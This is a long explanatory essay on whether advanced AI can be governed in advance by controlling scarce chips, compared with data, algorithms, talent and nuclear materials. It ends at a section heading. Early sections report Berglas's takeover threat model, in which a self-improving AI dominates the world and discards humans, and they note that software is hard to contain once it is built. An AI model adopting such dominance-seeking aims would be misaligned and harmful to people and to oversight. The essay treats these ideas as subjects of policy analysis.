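# Can advanced AI be controlled before it exists? Scarce chips, spreading know-how and completion by a small group

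## The argument that AI must be controlled while its ingredients are scarce

Discussions of controlling artificial intelligence (AI) usually concern how a finished system behaves, but control can also begin earlier, with rules on who may build a system, when, and whether anyone may build it at all. Governments can restrict what builders need, as they do with explosives and some poisons, provided that at least one necessary ingredient is hard to get. The choke-point argument applies this reasoning to AI. It holds that a dangerous capability can be governed only while some ingredient of it remains scarce and controllable. A choke point is an ingredient that every route to the capability needs and that few suppliers can provide. For AI, the usual candidate is the advanced computer chip. Some who propose it add that it will not work forever, because better methods let builders reach the same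 capability with fewer chips.

### What goes in and what comes out

Making a phone app that translates restaurant menus takes all the ingredients on a small scale. The app's makers collected millions of sentences with their translations, which are the data. They wrote a program that guesses a translation, compares it with the right answer and adjusts a large set of numbers so that the next guess is a little closer. That procedure is the algorithm. They ran it repeatedly on specialised chips, and the computing power this took is the compute, which engineers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Skilled people chose the data, fixed the program and noticed when the results went wrong. The final numbers, saved in a file, are the weights.

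Training produces a model's weights, and running the model uses them. The company trains the app in a data centre over days or weeks, while the tourist runs it on a phone at the table with a tiny fraction of the compute. A large chatbot needs far more compute for both, and serving millions of users also takes data centres, but a single conversation uses almost no compute compared with training. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can skip the training, so a limit on training hardware does not affect them.

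### Starving a machine of processing power

Anthony Berglas made an early version of the choke-point argument in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (2008), an essay he revised until 2012. He feared that a computer about as good at programming as people are could write an improved copy of itself, that the copy could write a better one, and that intelligence would grow like a nuclear chain reaction. He argued that an intelligence good at world domination would then, by definition, dominate the world, and he saw no reason for it to keep humans around to compete for resources.

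Berglas tried to work out how near this was. Desktop computers of the time understood speech almost as well as people, and he reckoned that speech takes up well over 0.01% of the human brain's volume. A machine ten thousand times faster than a desktop would therefore at least match the whole brain, and specialised hardware could soon reach that speed. The software was still missing, and for this he made a second calculation. The human genome would fit on an audio compact disc, which holds about 700 megabytes. If 1.5% of the genome encodes genes, a tenth of those genes bear on intelligence, and 1% of these differ between chimpanzees and people, the difference is roughly 0.01 megabytes (700 × 0.015 × 0.1 × 0.01). Berglas concluded that a few clever insights might solve the problem quite suddenly.

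The calculation is crude because it measures only the change from an ape, which itself took evolution a very long time to produce. A short program can also be extremely hard to find. But if the missing insight really is that small, it will spread easily, which is what matters for control. Berglas compared stopping people from building intelligent computers to stopping the spread of knowledge. He thought that once the work was close to its goal, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could "push it over the line".

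Chips, by contrast, take large investments, ultra-pure silicon, extremely precise machinery and big teams with many specialities, and nobody makes them in a garage. Berglas therefore proposed a moratorium on faster computers, which would make it illegal to build the chips and so deprive any AI of computing power. He cited as a precedent the control of nuclear fuel, which is much harder to make than the rest of the bomb. Since existing computers might already be fast enough, he would ideally also have weakened new processors and destroyed old ones. A 10-megahertz processor with a megabyte of memory, roughly a 1990 desktop, was a thousand times weaker than the machines of his day but still ran nearly every useful program except high-definition games.

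Berglas thought of AI as a program that people write. He mentioned neural networks, the technique behind today's systems, but described what they learn as unintelligible arrays of numbers, probably of limited use for higher reasoning. His ban was meant to deny a finished program the hardware to run on. A trained system needs hardware for training as well as for running, so hardware controls can restrict it at more stages than he claimed. The finished system is no easier to contain, though, because, as Berglas saw, an artificial intelligence is only software, which anyone can copy to another machine.

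### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. A dangerous AI needs both know-how and hardware.
2. Nobody can contain the know-how.
3. Governments can contain the hardware.
4. Better know-how lowers the amount of hardware that a dangerous AI needs.
5. So control over hardware works only for a time.

Berglas's essay contains the first three premises. It does not state premise 4 outright, though Berglas comes close in worrying that existing computers may already suffice. The premise does appear in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. Among the ways in which such systems might suddenly multiply, the survey lists a conceptual breakthrough that lets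 AGIs run on far less hardware. Sotala and Yampolskiy were writing about running AGIs, but better methods can also reduce the computation needed to train them, at a rate that has to be measured.

The conclusion does not quite follow even if premise 4 is granted. Control holds as long as the hardware that a dangerous AI needs (*H*) exceeds the most that a group outside the controls can get (*L*). Premise 4 is that *H* falls, but the conclusion requires *H* to fall below *L*. If even the cleverest design needs a minimum amount of computation, and that minimum keeps *H* above *L*, hardware control could last indefinitely. *L* rises as chips get cheaper and accumulate in homes and offices, which is why Berglas wanted to destroy old processors as well as ban new ones. Premise 2 is stronger than it needs to be, because know-how that leaks slowly would lead to the same result later.

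The argument's five lines don't show that temporary control is futile, though people often add that claim. Supporting it would require showing that the time gained is worth nothing, or less than what is given up for it. Berglas did not draw that conclusion. He called his proposal crude and hoped that it might put off annihilation by a few decades or centuries. He wrote that limiting hardware need not stop research into safe AI and that it "just gives us more time".

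### Doubts about containing hardware

Berglas later gave up premise 3. Sotala and Yampolskiy report in a footnote, citing personal communication, that he no longer believes it possible to restrict hardware effectively or to prevent AGI in any other way. They don't give his reasons. He has since written a book, *When Computers Can Think*, and the old essay now carries a notice that the book's website has superseded it.

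Berglas's essay gave one good reason for doubt when it noted that people could combine ordinary computers into supercomputers or botnets (networks of hijacked machines). Sotala and Yampolskiy cite estimates that the largest botnets contained between a few thousand and 350,000 machines. By Berglas's rule, ten thousand desktops match a brain, so a botnet of 350,000 would have had the raw power of thirty-five brains. This overstates the botnet's power, because its machines exchange data over slow connections and cannot work together like one fast computer. With 1990-era processors, which were a thousand times weaker, matching one brain would take ten million machines by the same rule. On these figures, a ban on new chips alone would have come too late, and only the much harsher policy of removing old ones would have had any effect.

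The supercomputers of the day are another reason a well-informed person in 2012 could reasonably have thought that the necessary hardware was already available. The survey quotes two estimates of the brain's capacity, 10¹⁴ operations per second from the roboticist Hans Moravec and 10¹⁷ from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In November 2012 the fastest supercomputer reached 10¹⁶. The comparison is rough, because the two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand and, as Sotala and Yampolskiy warn, the units for brains and computers are not directly comparable. The later history of AI gives premise 3 more support. The most capable systems came out of enormous training runs on specialised chips, which would be hard to replicate on hijacked desktop computers.

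MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, first issued the survey as a 60-page technical report. The survey discusses hardware limits briefly under "relinquishment", the abandonment of technology that could lead to AGI. Alongside Berglas, it cites the essayist Gwern Branwen, who argued that Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of chips, depends on a small number of expensive, centralised factories that are easy to regulate and cannot be built in secret. Sotala and Yampolskiy do not answer this point. They conclude that relinquishment as a whole is not "a viable class of proposals", because no society has ever permanently given up a general, multi-use technology of this sort and they see no theoretical reason to expect one to.

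That verdict depends heavily on the words "for good". The environmental writer Bill McKibben had offered historical examples of restraint, including China's renunciation of seafaring in the 1400s and Japan's of firearms in the 1600s. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. This is true, and a fair answer to anyone who hopes for permanent abstention. But it is a rather weak answer to Berglas, who asked for decades or centuries, since by McKibben's account China's navy came long after it renounced seafaring.

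Their objections to regulating research are stronger, and they also apply to hardware. Regulation has to be worldwide, because a single country that stays out could bring on the catastrophe. Whoever first owns AGI stands to gain a huge military and economic advantage, so one country's restraint may encourage another to hurry. No agreed line separates ordinary AI from AGI, so it is hard to define what the law forbids. Several writers they cite expect secret AGI projects to be much harder to detect than nuclear ones, since they need less infrastructure. Sotala and Yampolskiy partly disagree, because cutting-edge research tends to require major investments that even modest surveillance might detect. That reply helps only while the investments stay large, which is the subject of premise 4. On balance they support regulation, though they do not know which form would work best. States have successfully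 regulated many technologies internationally, and Sotala and Yampolskiy think an arms race over AGI would be one of the worst possible outcomes.

The survey rejects hardware limits but accepts regulation. These positions are slightly at odds, because a rule about chips is a kind of regulation and, by Branwen's reasoning, an unusually enforceable one. The hardware limit the survey actually rejects is a permanent ban on progress in computing.

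### Preventing, delaying, and choosing who comes first

Much of the disagreement arises because people who want control before AI exists have different aims. Some want to prevent advanced AI from being built. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, took this position in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023). Rejecting a six-month pause as inadequate, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions. The argument's conclusion nearly defeats this aim, because prevention would end if hardware control lapsed, unless another choke point had been found or people had learned to build such systems safely. If they had learned to do so, the ban would have succeeded, but as a delay.

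Berglas wanted delay, which is compatible with all five steps. Its value depends on what happens in the meantime. The survey describes Bostrom's idea of differential technological progress, which means holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that make them less hazardous. A freeze on chips fits that plan if safety research can continue without faster chips. By contrast, Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, whom the survey also cites, suggest investing in AGI early, while tools and hardware are still primitive enough to keep progress slow and gradual. The underlying problem is overhang, unused potential that lets ability jump once a missing component becomes available. If cheap computers accumulate for years before anyone finds the right software, thousands or millions of AGIs could start running almost at once. This problem can equally serve as an argument for Berglas's moratorium,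 which would keep the stock of computers from growing.

The remaining aim is to settle who builds the system first. Berglas discusses it through Yudkowsky's older proposal that programmers might create a "Friendly" AI that would not hurt people. If the first AI were friendly, it would have a head start in reprogramming itself and could stop unfriendly ones from developing. Berglas thought this was wishful. He argued that an AI gains nothing by being friendly, and that natural selection favours whichever AI is best at dominating. He also argued from natural selection in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, a forum post announcing his book. The post disputes the view that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

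Hardware controls meant to determine who builds advanced AI first must restrict rivals and exempt the favoured builder, whereas Berglas's moratorium applies to everyone. The favoured builder must also use its lead time, the interval before many others reach the same capability, to deal with the risk from later builders. Otherwise, its own care only delays that risk until they catch up. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that making some AGIs safe is not enough, because nearly all of them must be safe or something must keep the rest from doing serious harm.

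## Why chips are easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models

Premise 3 of the choke-point argument is that governments can contain the hardware. Berglas supported it mainly by pointing out that nobody makes chips in a garage, and he later gave up the premise. Sastry, Heim and colleagues defended it much more fully in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They compare compute with the other ingredients of AI and claim that it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is concentrated.

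### The four properties

An ingredient is detectable if outsiders can notice when someone gathers or uses a lot of it. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a supercomputer announced by Amazon's cloud business, with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Eight of these chips draw 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole machine would draw more than 25 megawatts even without cooling. Such a machine needs a large building, a power supply and permits, all of which are hard to hide. But a builder might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and a satellite image of a known data centre doesn't show whether its chips are training an AI or doing ordinary computing.

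An ingredient is excludable if whoever holds it can keep others from using it. Anyone who wants to use an AI chip must own it or rent time on it from a cloud provider, which can always cut off access. A chip also has a finite capacity, so two people cannot use the same computing power at once. But once someone has published a dataset or a method, anybody can copy it for almost nothing, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

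Compute is quantifiable because chips can be counted and each type has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth. People can therefore report amounts of compute and check those reports. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, converts different chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds with that of an H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, based on earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Those chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

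Chip counts are less certain where sellers have something to hide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two estimates of China's total, about 2.7 million H100-equivalents from adding up supplies and about 2.8 million from adding up the work that Chinese companies need chips for. The close match may be partly luck, because the writer who made the second estimate admits that it involved a good deal of guessing.

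The supply chain for AI chips is concentrated, with a few companies dominating its key steps. The supply is also inelastic, meaning that producers cannot expand it quickly, because new competitors face high barriers.

Sastry and colleagues rate each ingredient on all four properties, along with the trained model that comes out at the end:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
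|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (compute) | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained models (weights) | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The ratings are judgements, and some are debatable. "Medium" for the excludability of data and weights looks like an average of two different conditions. A company can keep a dataset or a set of weights to itself quite well until it publishes them or someone steals them, and after that it has hardly any control. The "high" for trained models in the last column needs a similar qualification. Only tens of organisations develop AI at the frontier, so the first copy of a leading model comes from one of a few places, but later copies can come from anyone who has the file.

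Skilled people are harder to control than chips but easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models. A government can attract them with research money or turn them away by refusing visas, but it can't count talent as it counts chips. Measures such as citation counts vary between fields and favour older researchers. Civil liberties also rightly limit how far a state may control where people work and what they think about. Researchers can also exert control by withholding their labour. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a US defence contract, after its employees protested.

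### From the lithography machine to the cloud

A government can act to control chips at several points between the factory equipment and the finished data centre. An early one is lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which are needed for the most advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues report that these machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and that, by some accounts, a manufacturer could produce high-end chips without them, though much less efficiently.

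The next step is fabrication, where TSMC of Taiwan dominates. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* gives it 75% of the market among pure-play foundries, companies that make chips to other firms' designs. Samsung has 6% and SMIC, a Chinese foundry, has 5%. TSMC's share was 65% in the second quarter of 2024, so fabrication has become more concentrated. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC a similar share, 72.5%, for the second quarter of 2026.

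Those percentages cover chips of every kind, including simple ones for household goods. TSMC's share has been larger for the most advanced processes, and Sastry and colleagues cite a figure of about 90% for the newer generations in 2020. Competition has picked up a little since then. Intel and Samsung both had chips from the newest generation, 2-nanometre, on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TechInsights, in its *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), did not expect TSMC's first until the third. An early release does not guarantee bulk supply, however, and Counterpoint notes that Samsung still has to raise the proportion of usable chips it gets from that process.

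Fabrication is not always the main constraint on the supply of AI chips. In 2025, the bottlenecks were advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the processors themselves, according to a finding in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for March 2026. Controls could therefore target more than one step, and the best target may change from year to year.

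Nvidia leads in chip design, with over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors in the figures that Sastry and colleagues use. Its share of all AI computing power is smaller because some large buyers design their own chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google has almost 4 million H100-equivalents in TPUs, the chips it designs itself. Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents in all, roughly a quarter of the world's total, so its TPUs alone make up nearly a fifth. TPUs do not make chips much harder to control, since Google is also a very large company that regulators can easily reach.

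The supply chain ends with the companies that own the chips and rent them out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the three largest clouds. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, own little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A government could therefore regulate them through their suppliers. Epoch AI calculates that the three cloud companies, together with Meta and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The dataset does not capture every owner, but it shows ownership becoming more concentrated, as chip production has at TSMC.

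The chips are also concentrated geographically. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including what China makes for itself. Epoch AI's ownership estimates put Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but they exclude smuggled chips and any compute those companies rent abroad.

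### Gwern Branwen's case for the factories

In *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), Gwern Branwen identified the chip factory, or fab, as the bottleneck for progress in computing, twelve years before Sastry and colleagues wrote. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited his argument but did not answer it. Branwen was asking which of two technologies might arrive first. One was whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a human brain, which he expected to need enormous computing power. The other was AI designed from scratch, which might need far less if someone found efficient algorithms. Slower hardware would then delay emulation more than AI. The essay therefore supports premise 3, but it also raises the possibility that hardware limits would be less effective against designed AI. Branwen examined only whether slowing Moore's law was feasible and did not recommend it. He thought slowing it could cause severe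 economic harm.

Much of Branwen's evidence concerns cost. A fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and TSMC planned one costing more than $26 billion. As costs rose, companies dropped out. Twenty manufacturers could make the older 130-nanometre chips, but only five could make the 22- and 20-nanometre chips that were new in 2012. The rise was uneven. Under Rock's law, an industry rule of thumb, the cost of chip-making tools doubles every four years, but his figures for 1998 and 2010 imply that a fab's cost doubled about every seven. He also quotes a 2003 estimate that fabs cost no more than they had in the late 1990s.

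Branwen argues that regulators who put pressure on big chip plants would not scatter production among many small ones, because the advantage of size is too large. Manufacturers work better and more cheaply as they make more of a product, a pattern that researchers have found in about sixty areas of production. Small plants would lose most of that benefit. Even if regulation did break up the industry, chips would cost more and improve more slowly, which is what the regulators wanted.

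He also thought it would be very hard to build a competitive fab in secret. A fab can use around 60 megawatts of power and 40 miles of pipe for ultrapure water, and the crane for one Intel plant arrived in about 250 truckloads. Counterfeit electronics look like a better comparison than illegal drugs, because drug laboratories survive by being small and using old, simple chemistry. Counterfeit electronics come from legitimate factories, some of which make extra goods when they are supposed to be idle. This suggests regulators should worry more about chips being diverted from lawful factories than about hidden ones, and the smuggling of chips into China supports this.

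### Hard drives after the 2011 floods

Branwen used the 2011 floods in Thailand to study what happens to a concentrated industry when its supply suddenly shrinks. In October of that year, the floods hit a region with a quarter of the world's capacity for making hard drives. Until then, the price of storage had halved about every year. Branwen had bought a 1.5-terabyte drive for $51 in March 2011, so a year later about $50 should have bought 3 terabytes. Instead, the cheapest drive he could find was a 2-terabyte one for $120. He estimated that the floods had set prices back by two years.

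After the flood raised drive prices, Branwen was interested in whether they would return to their earlier trend, since research had continued and improvements might have been waiting for the factories to reopen. They did not. Branwen had assumed only that the old rate of decline would resume from the higher price, and even this was too optimistic. He predicted about 79 gigabytes per dollar for August 2014, but the real figure was 33. Backblaze, a company that buys drives in bulk to store customers' backups, took until September 2013 to get back to the cost per gigabyte it had paid two years earlier. Its costs then kept falling, but more slowly than before. They dropped by only 26% between January 2015 and January 2017, compared with 45% between January 2009 and January 2011.

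Progress in hard drives might have slowed even without the flood, because the industry and its market were also changing. Mergers had cut the number of manufacturers from scores to three, and Branwen himself notes that fewer competitors may have felt less pressure to cut prices. Buyers were also moving from desktop computers to tablets. The episode therefore doesn't quite show that a single shock can permanently change a technology's path. At most it shows that a concentrated industry can take years to recover from a loss of capacity, and that progress may not speed up afterwards to make up for the lost time.

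Another of Branwen's cases, however, suggests that a large market share doesn't always make a supplier a choke point. In July 1993, a fire at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan removed most of the world's supply of an epoxy resin used in packaging memory chips. Memory prices rose sharply, and the shortage lasted until the end of 1995. Yet the industry found plenty of alternatives to the resin within a week, and the analyst Branwen quotes blames other causes for the length of the shortage. Sumitomo had an overwhelming share of the market, but its resin was replaceable, so it was never a true choke point. ASML's machines seem much closer to being one, since an alternative would have to match decades of development.

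### Do controls create their own competitors?

The chip industry is concentrated now, but that could change. Controls may even speed up the change, because a country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to make them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China since October 2022, and Sastry and colleagues report that new Huawei phones soon led observers to worry that the policy was pushing China towards independence. They also give the standard reply, that China was working towards independence long before the controls. That is true, and in 2012 Branwen was already describing heavy Chinese subsidies for chip-making. But the controls may still have made China try harder, and nobody can observe what its industry would have done without them.

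There is some evidence that the controls have helped Chinese suppliers at home by reducing competition from Nvidia. According to estimates in Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while about a million Nvidia processors reached China legally. By April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. Epoch AI attributes this to a halt in official Nvidia exports after the United States tightened its rules on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules.

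Still, Huawei is a long way behind in absolute terms. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and the figure could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. SMIC's revenue was up 20% in the second quarter of 2026, but TrendForce attributes that growth mainly to early buying of parts for PCs and notebooks and to orders for the supporting chips in AI servers, so it is weak evidence of SMIC's ability to make the main processors. Counterpoint Research puts SMIC's share of the foundry market at 6% in mid-2024 and 5% in late 2026.

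Branwen passed on a forecast by the architect of Loongson, a Chinese processor, that it would match Intel and its peers in about 2031. For AI chips, that date now looks too early. After four years of export controls, no supplier has emerged that could replace the existing supply chain. On this evidence the objection is weaker than it sounds, though it may look stronger in ten years.

Comparisons with Nvidia can mislead, however, because Nvidia's output is growing so fast that Huawei's share could shrink while its production rises. The choke-point argument depends on whether someone outside the controls can get as much hardware as a dangerous AI needs, and at any given time that amount is fixed, whatever Nvidia sells. The middle estimate for smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would fill 33 supercomputers the size of the one Amazon announced. A large country can therefore obtain a great deal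 of compute despite the controls, even if it remains far behind the leader. A small group has no domestic chipmaker like Huawei to supply it, and it would struggle to smuggle on the scale that Epoch AI infers from customs data, which suggest that more than $3 billion worth of chips reached China through Malaysia. The controls' leakiness against a state with a chip industry is therefore fairly weak evidence of how they would work against a few people with modest means.

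### Chips already sold, and chips at home

Export controls and factory rules apply to new chips, but the world already has more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Governments can't easily recall these, especially from a country that opposes the controls. Most of them arguably don't need recalling, because they sit in the data centres of a few American companies. These companies can refuse customers, and a government with authority over them can require them to. That doesn't help with chips in unfriendly or unknown hands. Possible measures listed by Sastry and colleagues include hardware that an authority could restrict remotely and an international registry of AI chips. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, discuss chips that could have fast connections to only a few others, and so couldn't be used in a huge training run. They concede that no such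 chips exist yet. Introducing them would not restrict the chips already sold.

Older chips soon become a small share of the total stock. By January 2026, the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue. But an old chip still does as many operations per second as when it was new, and it becomes more useful to someone outside the controls if better methods reduce the computation required.

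A gamer's graphics card does broadly the same kind of arithmetic as a data-centre chip. Graphics processors were made for drawing images, and deep learning took off around 2010 to 2012 when researchers began training neural networks on them. No free country is likely to register every gaming computer, and Sastry and colleagues don't want it to. They recommend leaving small-scale and non-AI computing out of the rules, partly to protect privacy. They think this would barely weaken the controls, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, which scattered home computers lack. They acknowledge that detection would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use lower-quality hardware.

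The exemption leaves a gap for models that were never large. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. Heim and colleagues accept that compute is a poor tool for governing a dangerous specialised model of that size, because a limit low enough to stop it would also stop many harmless ones.

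## What nuclear weapons and synthetic viruses show about controlling materials

Berglas pointed to the control of nuclear fuel as evidence that a ban on faster chips could work. He wrote that the difficulty of making that fuel "is why we are alive today." He admitted that the controls on bomb material were far from perfect but thought governments could tighten them if they had the will. He also asked whether anyone would welcome a safe, affordable car that ran on plutonium.

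Berglas claimed that fuel is the hard part of a bomb and that the difficulty of getting it has kept the bomb from spreading. Whatever the cause, the bomb has spread less than President Kennedy warned in 1963, when he said there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, gave them up.

### Three physicists and the open literature

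After France became the fourth country to test a nuclear bomb, in 1960, American analysts began to speak of the "Nth country", since any number of others might follow. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, set up the Nth Country Experiment to find out how hard it would be for a newcomer to design a bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the physicists the laboratory hired had little or no experience of nuclear physics.

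The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes government records, has collected the project's surviving papers. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, began work in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They had to design a weapon powerful enough to affect a small nation's foreign relations. They could read anything in the public literature and get help with computing, but they had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because a facial expression might have revealed that they were on the right track. The laboratory had expected the job to take a year, but it took until April 1967 and required about three person-years of work.

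Whether the design would have worked is less clear than most retellings suggest. F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain wrote a critique of it, but government censors have blacked out most of the text. In what remains, they report that Livermore's own calculations disagreed with the physicists' numbers and that confidence in the expected explosive power seemed unwarranted. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, concluded that there was no evidence of a success. His hunch was that the design would have produced an explosion of a few kilotons at most.

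James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, was more positive. Dobson remembered him saying that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein thought this remark too vague to settle anything. Records released since then slightly support Frank's view. Frank opened the official briefings by calling the experiment a success, and a State Department notice described the design as workable. But neither statement is a technical assessment, and the official who wrote the notice had heard the physicists' own briefing.

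Even if the design's soundness is doubtful, the project supports controlling material rather than knowledge, because producing plutonium would have taken far more money and people than designing the bomb. The project's papers estimate that an Nth country would need about $60 million for a plant to produce the plutonium, then about $10 million a year for uranium and the salaries of several hundred people. The design took a handful of people about three years. Keeping every design secret would therefore have added very little to a rival's total effort. Without plutonium, the rival would have had a design it could not build. Secrecy also could not hide the most useful fact, that a bomb was possible. The physicists noted that they had known this from the start, unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos.

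The experiment doesn't show that just anyone could have done the work. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank suggested they would not. Livermore hired selectively, and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

### Skill that nobody has written down

Since the experiment ended with a design on paper, it could not test the skills needed to build a bomb. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill passed on through practice and personal contact. If designers retired without training successors, this skill would be lost. A later generation would still have the physics textbooks, but it would have to reinvent much of the bomb.

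The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* sets out the historical evidence. During the war the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it with Stalin's full support, and still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain's copy also took longer than the original, even though several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

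The Soviet delay is weaker evidence than it looks because, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, the country also had to produce plutonium amid the ruins of a war. Nobody can say how much of the four years was spent on that and how much on learning to build the bomb. A fair test would need a country that got the blueprint and the plutonium at the same time. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with designers at Los Alamos and Livermore are more direct evidence about skill. Those laboratories had computer programs of up to a million lines for simulating explosions, yet the designers insisted that the programs did not replace human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling.

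Frank had held much the same view in the 1960s, even though he ran the best-known demonstration that bomb design is easy. He did not believe that a few pages could convey how to build a bomb. He told his audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer.

Premise 2 of the choke-point argument, that nobody can contain the know-how, is therefore too sweeping. Written knowledge spreads easily, but practical skill is scarce, and governments can influence it. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse. But MacKenzie and Spinardi caution that nothing they found rules out a crude device, made reasonably quickly by people willing to take short cuts, and they say that South Africa's programme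 did this to some extent. Wellerstein makes a related point about terrorists, who could do terrible damage with an explosion too small to be of military interest. Lack of skill is a serious obstacle to building a reliable arsenal, but it is a much smaller obstacle than lack of fuel for a few people who would settle for a poor weapon.

### Could countries make the fuel without help?

Natural uranium contains very little of the isotope that bombs need, so a country that wants uranium weapons must enrich it, usually with gas centrifuges. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, agree with Berglas that producing the fissile material, the fuel for the explosion, is the hardest step in building a bomb. They describe how the centrifuge spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea. If it spread this way, better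 export controls might have stopped it early.

R. Scott Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) concludes that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help and without any materials that export controls could withhold. It draws on the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and on American and British government studies that were once secret. Two other sources suggest that about two-thirds of countries with such programmes succeeded without outside help. Peter Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that 13 of the 20 states with enrichment plants had built them this way, and Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives 14 countries from a study of 21 programmes.

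Kemp's explanation is that the technology needed for nuclear weapons stood still while countries' own abilities grew. Engineering that was state of the art in the 1950s became ordinary, and he says the barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The amount of enriched uranium that a bomb needs hardly changed, but more and more countries could produce it. If Kemp is right, the choke point that Berglas presented as a model had stopped working against most states more than twenty years before Berglas wrote.

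The controls are still useful, and Kemp does not propose abolishing them. They restrict high-performance centrifuges and other routes to the bomb. They also slow a country down, because it has to develop its own machines and solve its own problems. Organisation can be a further barrier, and technology controls can make organisational weaknesses worse. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said that a state must still know how to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq seem to have failed at this. Michael Aaron Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* also lists institutions that can manage a large construction project among the things a nuclear programme needs.

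Extending the result from past programmes to "nearly all states" is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. Italy and Sweden, two of Kemp's cases, are rich industrial countries, so their success is only limited evidence about what a poor country could do. Kemp argues that the successful programmes used so few people and tools that many or most of today's developing countries could match them. But even a poor country has ministries, a budget and the power to keep a site closed for years, so we can learn very little from the study about what a small private group could do.

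### Why so few countries have the bomb

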